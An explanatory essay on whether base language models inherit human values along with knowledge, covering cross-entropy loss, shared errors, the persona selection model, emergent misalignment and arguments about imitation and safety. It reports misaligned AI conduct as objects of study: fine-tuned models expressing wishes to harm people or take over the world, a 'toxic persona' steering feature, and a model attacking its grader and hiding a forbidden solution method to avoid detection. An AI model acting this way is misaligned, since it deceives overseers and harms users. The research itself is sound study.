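# What base models inherit from human text beyond knowledge, and whether values come along the same way

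## What a base model learns, and how shared errors can test for copying

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It starts out as a base model, trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. Base models learn grammar and many facts this way. Language models also make some of the same reasoning errors as people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that both people and models tend to call a bad argument valid when its conclusion is believable. One explanation is that a network that learns to predict what people write picks up their habits of mind along with their knowledge. Whether it also picks up their values is a harder question, and the answer depends on exactly what the training does.

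### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, which are often shorter than a word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This split can make a model miscount letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Hardly any literate person would make that mistake, so some errors of language models do not come from errors in their training text.

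The network takes the tokens so far and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it would have given that token a higher probability. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

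The result is a base model. It will continue a recipe, a chess game or a quarrel on a web forum, and it has no built-in role as a helper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how companies such as Anthropic give it one. Developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the weights further in post-training so that the Assistant's turns come closer to what they want. The chatbots most people know have gone through post-training, and so have many of the models researchers test.

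### The prediction loss

Pretraining drives down a number called the cross-entropy loss. Write p for the distribution of the text, q for the distribution that the model computes, and x for a piece of text. The loss is the average, over text that comes from p, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

L(q) = E[−log q(x)]

A model that gave the actual text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The smaller the probability, the larger the loss, without limit. Now add and subtract log p(x) inside the average, and the loss falls into two parts:

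L(q) = E[−log p(x)] + E[log p(x) − log q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows its distribution exactly. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when the text follows p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Since the entropy does not depend on q, training can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

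Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) call the two parts the irreducible and reducible loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. For images, video and mathematics, they found the reducible part shrinks smoothly as models grow. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, so their curves do not show how far the largest language models of the time were from p.

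The same split holds for each context separately. The loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the same probability that it has after that context in the text. Some uncertainty always remains, which Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes to relevant information that is missing from the input and that no increase in model size can supply. For example, a forum thread may not show who will reply next or how much thought they will put into the reply.

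The formula for the loss doesn't include whether a sentence is true. If people write a false sentence after a given context 30% of the time, a model at the minimum of the loss also produces it 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that large training corpora contain many factual errors and that base models may replicate them. They also prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained none, so a base model's wrong answer is not necessarily copied. For example, birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

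### A mixture of authors

No single person wrote the training text, and p reflects that. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the distribution as a mixture:

p(y | c) = Σᵢ g(i | c) fᵢ(y | c)

Here fᵢ(y | c) is the probability that author i would continue the context c with y, and g(i | c) is the probability that c came from author i. Lawyers comment on questions of law more often than other people do, so g is higher for lawyers when c is a legal question.

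A well-known puzzle shows how this works. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? It costs 5 cents, but many people first think 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Suppose that 60% of replies on a forum say "10 cents" and 40% say "5 cents" (these numbers and the ones below are invented). A predictor that gives "10 cents" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A predictor built to be right, which gives "10 cents" only 5%, has an average loss of 1.82. The difference of 1.15 is the divergence, and pretraining reduces it. This pushes the network towards giving the wrong answer as often as people do, even if it can work out the right one.

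Suppose the forum has two kinds of authors. A third are careful and write "10 cents" 10% of the time. The other two thirds are hasty and write it 85% of the time, which gives 60% overall. Careful authors are also eight times as likely as hasty ones to open a reply by setting up an equation. When a reply opens that way, Bayes' rule raises the odds that its author is careful from 1:2 to 8:2, a probability of 80%. The best estimate of the probability of "10 cents" then drops to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 85%, or 25%, even though the puzzle and the model are the same.

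Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested on a toy scale whether a network does this sorting when nobody labels the authors. He generated 10,000 short documents for an imaginary encyclopedia, each with a single author from one of three equally common types. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. A small network trained on these documents then wrote new ones, of which 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training text. The new documents contradicted one another, as the training documents did, but most were internally consistent.

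The sorting is patchier with real web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, putting each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The finished model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly with no address in front of them, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. For an ordinary model trained without the addresses, adding well-chosen ones raised the average over ten tests only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A Wikipedia address did make both models' output less toxic. So a hint about the source can change an ordinary base model's tone while barely changing its accuracy, at least at this size, and real models can't be expected to follow the formula exactly.

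How a program draws tokens also matters. Many programs sample at a low "temperature", which favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero they always take the top one. In the forum example above, temperature zero would raise "10 cents" from 60% of the answers to all of them. After the equation, it would reduce that answer from 25% to none. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that low temperature works like a majority vote among the people the model learned from. Its chess models, trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000, played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was near zero.

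Abreu and colleagues got a similar effect with 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model that learned from their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. This works only if the mistakes are independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions. When most authors make the same mistake, it outnumbers the correct answer and the model learns it. Widespread biases, the kind that psychologists study, are therefore the human errors one would most expect to survive in a model's output.

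### Knowledge, dispositions and values

A base model trained on a thousand explanations of the bat-and-ball puzzle can state that the ball costs 5 cents, and a fact the model can produce is knowledge. The same model may still repeatedly answer "10 cents" when it continues hasty forum posts. A stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation is a disposition, and a model can have a disposition that contradicts its knowledge.

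A value is something an agent's choices aim at or protect, even when circumstances change. A shopkeeper who values honesty returns an overpayment whether or not anyone is watching. If the customer has already left, she looks for another way to return the money. Someone who only had the habit of counting out change correctly would do nothing at that point, because the habit does not cover the case.

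When people say that a model "has" a value, they may mean that it represents the value, expresses it, or is guided by it. A model represents honesty if something in its internal state tracks whether an author or character is honest. It expresses honesty if it produces text that praises honesty or shows somebody acting honestly. It is guided by honesty if honesty steers what the model itself does, and keeps doing so when the prompt, the character or the downsides of being honest change. A novelist can represent and express a villain's cruelty without being guided by it herself.

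Representation is the easiest of these to demonstrate. In Andreas's toy network, a linear readout of the internal state halfway through a document identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. The state also affected the output. When Andreas fixed the starting state to the average for A-type documents, 89% of the propositions the network generated were A-type. He also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, in which a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and forcing its value up or down made the generated reviews favourable or unfavourable.

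Even if an internal state affects the text a model writes, that doesn't show that the model is moved by a value. Andreas suggests a way to tell a desire from a belief. A belief carries a lot of information about what an agent has observed, while a desire carries a lot about what the agent does and is independent of what it has observed. A base model computes its picture of the author from the context, and a different context would produce a different picture. By Andreas's standard, the picture is therefore closer to a belief about somebody's desires than to a desire of the network's own. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their persona selection model treats the Assistant as one of many characters that a network can simulate, and they find it sensible to speak of a character's values but risky to speak of the network's.

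### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

If a base model and most people agree that seven times eight is 56, the model may have copied the answer or worked it out, and the agreement doesn't show which. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compared people with image-recognition networks, gives a formula for how often two observers would agree by chance. Two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the trials. If each is 95% accurate, that share is 90.5%.

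So Geirhos and colleagues tested whether two systems fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. The networks' errors were more alike than people's errors were. The overlap between networks and people was close to chance in two of the three experiments, which is good evidence that they approach the task differently, because systems with the same strategy would share errors. A high overlap would have been less informative, since systems with different strategies can also make the same errors.

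Scholars who reconstruct the family trees of hand-copied manuscripts use much the same idea. They draw the tree from shared errors alone, according to the University of Helsinki's *Common errors method*, because manuscripts may share a correct reading simply by preserving the original text. A shared error points to a common ancestor, according to the university's *Error*, if it meets two conditions given in *Error, indicative or significant*: several copyists could not easily have made it independently, and a later copyist could not easily have corrected it. Some scholars treat this as a matter of degree and give each variant a weight.

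For base models, the method needs an error that a learner would be unlikely to make without copying people, so more arbitrary mistakes give better evidence. The bat-and-ball puzzle is a poor test because its usual wrong answer, "10 cents", comes from an obvious shortcut, taking $1.00 from $1.10. Suppose a model that copies people gives this answer 60% of the time, and a system that has never seen a human answer but is prone to shortcuts gives it 50% of the time. The answer then favours copying by only 6 to 5. Suppose instead that a misprint in a popular book has led 60% of a forum to answer "7 cents", that a model copying the forum gives this answer at the same rate, and that an independent solver would give it once in a hundred tries. An answer of "7 cents" then favours copying by 60 to 1.

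Some bugs in computer code are arbitrary mistakes. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 real bugs that programmers had since fixed, gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line, and had them write the next line. On average, 44.44% of the bugs that the models produced matched the historical bug exactly, a rate that is hard to explain without copying. In one case, a programmer had typed "p1" where the line needed "p2", and GPT-3.5 typed "p1" too. That example alone is weaker evidence of copying, because a model that tends to repeat recent text could make the same mistake without having seen the original.

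Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more, as one would expect if they share data or parts, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. Of these, only overlapping text would count as copying from people.

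The error must also be present before post-training, which can correct an inherited mistake or introduce a new one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) measured how much post-training can change a model's predictions of human behavior. It compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, each pair from the same provider, on how well they predicted about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and similar games. In multi-round games, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. The post-trained models won by about 4 to 1 in single-round games and by about 2 to 1 on choices between simple lotteries.

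Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls a model towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps where people act roughly as textbook theory recommends, but hurts where they bluff and retaliate. A human-like error in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of copying until someone finds the same error in its base model. Several of the models Guo and colleagues tested were chatbots, including GPT-4o, which had the highest rate of exact matches at 82.61%.

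## The view that base models inherit human dispositions, values included

If base models copy people's mistakes, they may also copy people's dispositions, including their values. The strongest version of this view holds that a network can't predict well what people write without some model of what they believe, want and usually do. On this view, post-training then turns one of these models into an assistant, whose dispositions and values come from the people in the training text.

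### From predicting writers to simulating characters

Andreas set out the first half of this argument in 2022. He starts from a standard philosophical picture of action, in which people have beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and form intentions on the basis of both. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

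The training text contains only U. But U depends on B and D, so a network that can estimate B and D from the start of a document will predict the rest better. Suppose a document sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has argued this, so the network can't rely on having seen the next sentence before. It needs to estimate what else a person with that belief would believe.

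An author's desires matter in the same way. Andreas describes results on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. After an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so the difference seems to come from the kind of author each one implied. Andreas concludes only that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that these affect what the models write.

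In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, the essay that gave the idea of language models as simulators of characters its best-known label. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers had spent the previous decade debating whether an advanced AI should be an agent that pursues its own goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT models are none of these and are closer to a simulation of physics, which moves a falling rock and a fleeing deer by the same laws and has no stake in what happens to either. The main objection to inherited values starts from the point that the characters in the text have aims the simulator need not share.

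The training text contains a vast number of authors and characters, many of whom appear only briefly. A network can predict unfamiliar people better with general machinery that takes a few details about a person and predicts what such a person would do than by storing each person separately. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted the same job. In the model's continuation, David put his own ambitions first and wrote her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what David values and which of those values he would put first.

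### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, which extends this idea to chatbots by treating the Assistant as one of the simulated characters, or personas. They don't claim to have originated it, and they credit Andreas, janus and others.

Post-training, on this view, supplies evidence about who the Assistant is. Write h for a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x for a user's request and y for the reply that developers train the model to give. Then, roughly,

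P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

When a model is trained on a reply, characters who would probably have given that reply become more likely, and others less likely. Marks and colleagues expect training to work this way because adapting existing machinery is easier than building something new. Evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a new set for each, and they think training similarly adapts the model's machinery for simulating people.

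Some odd chatbot behaviour fits this picture. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Some of the borrowed characters are not human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal.

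If this account is right, a network acquires values as part of a character. When developers train it to give honest replies, they make honest characters more likely, and the network also picks up those characters' other traits, even if nobody trained for them. This is the account's most distinctive prediction, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a case where the unplanned traits were bad.

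### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

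The persona selection model can explain the second of these results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of the plausible Assistants are well-meaning and 1% are malicious. When a user asks for a simple function, a well-meaning Assistant leaves a security hole in it 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One reply with a hole raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had instead asked for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of Assistant would nearly always provide it, so the same reply would be little evidence of malice and the probability would stay near 1%.

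Developers can use this deliberately through "inoculation prompting", in which they keep the bad replies in the training set but change the requests to ask for them. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on insecure code in this way does not become broadly misaligned. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. This is good evidence that the model learns more than the code itself, because the code is the same with the original or the changed requests.

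The pattern extends beyond code and malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the 19th century. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

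Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. They also got the effect from reinforcement learning in which a grader gave high scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned a character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

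These experiments both support and weaken the claim about values, though. A few thousand examples were enough to replace a helpful character with a malicious one, and reversing such a change took even fewer. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. This makes sense if the network can portray either character, but neither character's values seem to constrain the network much.

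### Persona features and the text that activates them

Wang and colleagues also looked for the misaligned characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, all of which had become more active, and added each one to the model's internal activity, which is called steering. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. In pretraining documents, this feature is active on quotes from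 morally questionable characters.

This evidence connects the chatbot's behaviour to characters in the training text, but it doesn't show that the text about those characters caused the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. Steering with a single feature in one Gemma model raised the rate to 62%. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

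Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found fan pages about villains, stories of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion posts. If the features came from text like this, training on more of it might bring out the misaligned character. To test this, they had a language model write a matching user request for each document, and trained the models to reply with a cleaned-up version of the document. This mostly failed to produce misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

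The method worked better when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, the larger Gemma model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents. So the subject matter contributed, but only when it was presented as an assistant's replies or in a language model's phrasing. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

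One can explain the failure in terms of characters, since a person who writes a fan page about a villain is usually not a villain. Vetter and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, in which fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role and machine-written answers do this more efficiently. An experiment described by Marks and colleagues supports the idea. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Text can evidently change the Assistant's behavior when it describes the Assistant, but may not when it describes other people's cruelty.

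The evidence for a link to human dispositions is still incomplete. All four models had gone through post-training, and the web documents stood in for training data that the models' developers have not published. The feature that produced the 62% rate is also active when users try to talk a chatbot into an "evil" mode. People hardly wrote such text before chatbots existed, so the character behind it may come as much from writing about AI as from human cruelty.

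### The Assistant before post-training

If post-training selects a character, something like that character should exist beforehand. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the activity toward the other end seemed to make a model stop identifying itself as an assistant, and emotional conversations could cause a drift in that direction without anyone altering the activity directly. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

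Base models appear to represent the Assistant before they are trained to act as it. An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on whether they also favor what the Assistant prefers. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, and had models predict how the coin landed. In one version, heads meant working out a probability for two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

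A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the base model made the better prediction. The base model probably represents the difference between a dice problem and mass poisoning well, but that difference didn't influence its guess. In the post-trained model, the Assistant's preferences affected even the prediction of a coin toss in somebody else's message. This supports the view that the Assistant has something like values, and suggests that post-training allowed those values to influence the network. This is only one kind of test, and a base model might still show preferences in a story where a character's choice decides what happens.

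### Hopeful, wary and language-based versions

People who accept most of this mechanism disagree about what it passes on. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* takes the optimistic view. It criticizes how people use Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The essay accepts this as a point of logic but considers it misleading for language models. Human text is full of promises that bind the speaker, accusations that call for a response and excuses that concede a standard. A network can't predict such text well without learning how these things work.

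The essay calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm relate to each other. Post-training then selects from this prior, so one should expect partial alignment by default. The essay says that models "inherit all of us", not only the best of humanity. It discusses Anthropic's Mythos model, which tried to attack an automated grader that had rejected its work. In rare cases, Mythos also solved a problem by a forbidden method, then solved it again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares this to the shortcuts of a desperate professional and finds no sign of an alien goal.

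It names two findings that would count against the view. The first is that a prompt's framing doesn't affect how much base models behave like people. The Professor Smith result already makes this unlikely, and a pure predictor with no values would pass the test just as easily. The second is that developers can align a system trained without any human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they can align a language model. Even if they can't, the reason may be that such a system hasn't learned what people mean by "harm". Both tests concern whether pretraining teaches a model about human norms, which few critics deny.

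The essay later makes a riskier prediction that some improvements in alignment should arrive "for free" as base models get larger and learn more about human norms. TruthfulQA gives a little evidence against this, since larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones with the ordinary prompt. The models date from 2022 or earlier and the questions target popular misconceptions, so this doesn't settle much. But it is the right kind of test, because it measures what models do when nobody asks them to be careful.

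Roger Dearnaley accepts the same mechanism but worries about the result. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, he describes pretraining as distilling human intelligence into a network. Evolution shaped humans to look after themselves and their relatives, so they usually cooperate because they benefit from it. He calls people "allied with each other, not aligned". Employers and employees, for example, act as if they had each other's interests at heart until the employee resigns or the employer starts laying people off. An AI far more capable than people would gain nothing from such an alliance, so if it cooperated for human-like reasons, it would have no reason to continue. Dearnaley concludes that human text is a bad example for base models, which pick up the capability for deceit, power-seeking, laziness and greed from it. He proposes adding perhaps a trillion tokens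 of synthetic text about AIs that care for people and want nothing for themselves.

The weak point of this argument is the word "capability". A model that can write a convincing swindler has the capability for deceit, but so does a novelist who can write one. Dearnaley needs the further claim that self-interest will shape the Assistant's behaviour when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The training text also describes devoted nurses and honest accountants, and post-training may select a character like them. It would count against his version if models portraying helpful professionals remained just as helpful when the character had nothing to gain. Human-looking misconduct like that of Mythos doesn't favour either Dearnaley or the Cosmos Institute, since both expect it. They disagree about how common it will be when a prompt neither invites nor discourages it.

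A third version starts from how people acquire values. Children dislike pain without being taught to, but any view they have about plagiarism is learned. On this view, children learn concepts such as fairness and loyalty largely from what others say, and they learn in the same way which ones people praise and which they blame. When hunger or danger doesn't settle a choice, people often ask themselves what they should do and answer using these concepts. If people learn values through language in this way, then a language model trained on human text learns them from much the same source as a child does.

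*Nature < Nurture for AIs* makes a related argument against the idea that AIs will share human concepts but have arbitrary values. Values are built from concepts, so whatever leads different minds to the same concepts may make their values similar too. An AI that wanted to maximise paperclips, for example, would need a concept of a paperclip. The essay concludes that training matters more than what a mind is made of, though it concedes that even large base models are "pretty alien".

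The comparison with children supports less than it seems to. A child learns that people call lying wrong, but she also feels good when they approve of her and bad when they are angry. These rewards help turn the concept into something she acts on. A base model learns that the word "liar" tends to come with condemnation, but pretraining has no separate reward that would make it avoid lying. The third version therefore gives a good reason to expect base models to represent human values in detail, but later training must make those values guide behaviour. It predicts that post-training should need little data to do this, and that models should inherit values people acquire mostly without words, such as a parent's attachment to a newborn, less well than values people argue about. If models inherited both equally well, language would not be the special channel that this version assumes.

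### Whether the persona account could fail

The training text contains almost every kind of person, so whatever a model does, someone can probably find a character who would have done the same. If training on insecure code had left GPT-4o as friendly as before, a supporter of the persona account could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, and that the model had correctly taken on their character.

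Suppose that 79% of the plausible Assistants are competent, 20% are careless and 1% are malicious, and that malicious ones leave a security hole half the time. If careless ones also do so half the time, more insecure examples don't change the odds between careless and malicious. The competent ones soon become improbable, but the probability of malice never gets above about 5%. If careless ones leave a hole only 10% of the time, malice becomes the leading explanation after two insecure examples and reaches about 86% after three. The account therefore predicts emergent misalignment only if the training code looks worse than what a careless programmer would write. Researchers could check this in advance by measuring the probability a base model assigns to the code after a description of each kind of programmer.

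The formula is also only a rough guide to what training does. Vetter and colleagues used 5,400 examples for each subject, which should make a strict Bayesian almost certain about the Assistant's character. Yet at least 65% of their misaligned models' answers did not count as misaligned. This doesn't refute the account, because a malicious character may often give a normal answer. But Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which fine-tuning amounts to updating on evidence, is somewhat too strong.

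Marks and colleagues also accept that behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their view. Language models do make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The researchers compare these mistakes to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known any better, or may be using the digits to send a coded message. Only the coded message would show that the author was doing something other than portraying a character. The researchers put most of the models' strange mistakes down to ignorance, meaning that the network isn't able to portray a competent assistant any better.

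That answer works well for "strawberry", since tokens hide the individual letters, but less well for another of their examples, where the model clearly had the ability. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, opened its reply by calling it incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that it was combining two conflicting pictures of the Assistant, one in which it says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one in which it is knowledgeable. But a habit of saying no, with no character behind it, would explain the reply equally well.

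A model could also fail in a different way, by serving a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar. It could also learn to portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the user is still misled. Someone who understood both characters' values perfectly would not predict the deception, because it comes from the switching. Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour works like this, but they expect that much heavier post-training would allow more of it.

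## The view that predicting people does not pass on what they value

In the Alice and Bob example, the network misleads the user even though neither character does. People who doubt that base models inherit values start from this difference between a network and the characters it writes. A detective can learn enough about what a burglar wants to predict his next target without wanting it herself. On this view, pretraining teaches a network what people value but gives it no reason to value the same things.

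### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a well-known version of this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Writing the page is easy, because the author can pick the primes first and multiply them. A network is given the product first, so to predict the rest it has to do the much harder task of factoring. If the smaller factor always comes first, the product determines exactly what follows, so the entropy of the factors is zero and all the loss on them is reducible. A model that guesses the digits of a 50-digit factor at random has a loss of 50 × ln 10, or about 115,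 while a model that could factor the product would have a loss of zero. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this for large primes. He argues that training keeps rewarding skill well beyond what the author needed.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a paper's results section from their measurements, but a network has to predict the results without seeing those measurements. An author may spend days polishing a paragraph, while GPT-4 had to predict each token of it in perhaps 200 steps of computation.

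Yudkowsky also argues that an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are. The same could be true of values. He also objects to the idea that a network consists of powerful machinery for simulating people plus a simpler part that picks the person. A mind might hear you make up three nonsense words and give a 20% probability to your next one, "mongo". Working out who is speaking in that much detail would be much harder than saying "mongo". Because predicting a person is so different from being one, Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if a network did it by thinking as people do.

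One critic replied that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had only meant that training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. That narrower claim is correct, but it doesn't establish how the network thinks. A student preparing for a harder exam than her classmates may still solve the questions the exams share the same way they do. The argument shows only that a network could predict people's values without sharing them.

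Another reply is that a language model acts only through text drawn from its predictions. If those predictions are accurate, a model continuing a generous woman's letters will offer money as often as she would, whether or not the model itself cares about anyone. Yudkowsky's comparison of the model to an actress is then a worry only if the model sometimes stops imitating people, either because it has an aim of its own or because it reaches a situation that its training text doesn't prepare it for.

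### Whether a predictor would pursue its own aims

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person.

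The formula for the loss gives a rough idea of how good the imitation has to be. Suppose that nobody would ever respond to a certain prompt with some disastrous act, but the model does so with probability ε. All human responses then fall among the alternatives, to which the model gives a total probability of only 1 − ε, so

D(p‖q) ≥ −log(1 − ε), and therefore ε ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

If the divergence over the whole response is 0.01, the model commits the act at most 1% of the time. But divergence adds up over tokens, so at 0.001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 1, and the limit rises to 63%. Accurate prediction therefore gives a strong guarantee for short responses, a weak one for long projects, and none for prompts unlike the training text.

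Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve some part of the network taking over. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the network that makes those choices would be aiming for accuracy, and it could be more accurate if it controlled more of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. It has only ever seen its choices have effects inside the calculation, so the simplest theory it could form is that they have no effects outside it.

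In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate people making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner only produces a plan, which something else has to carry out. If a network works out which emails would get computers built, nothing happens until somebody sends them. This answer is weaker for a chatbot that can send email, though it would still send the emails it predicts its character would send.

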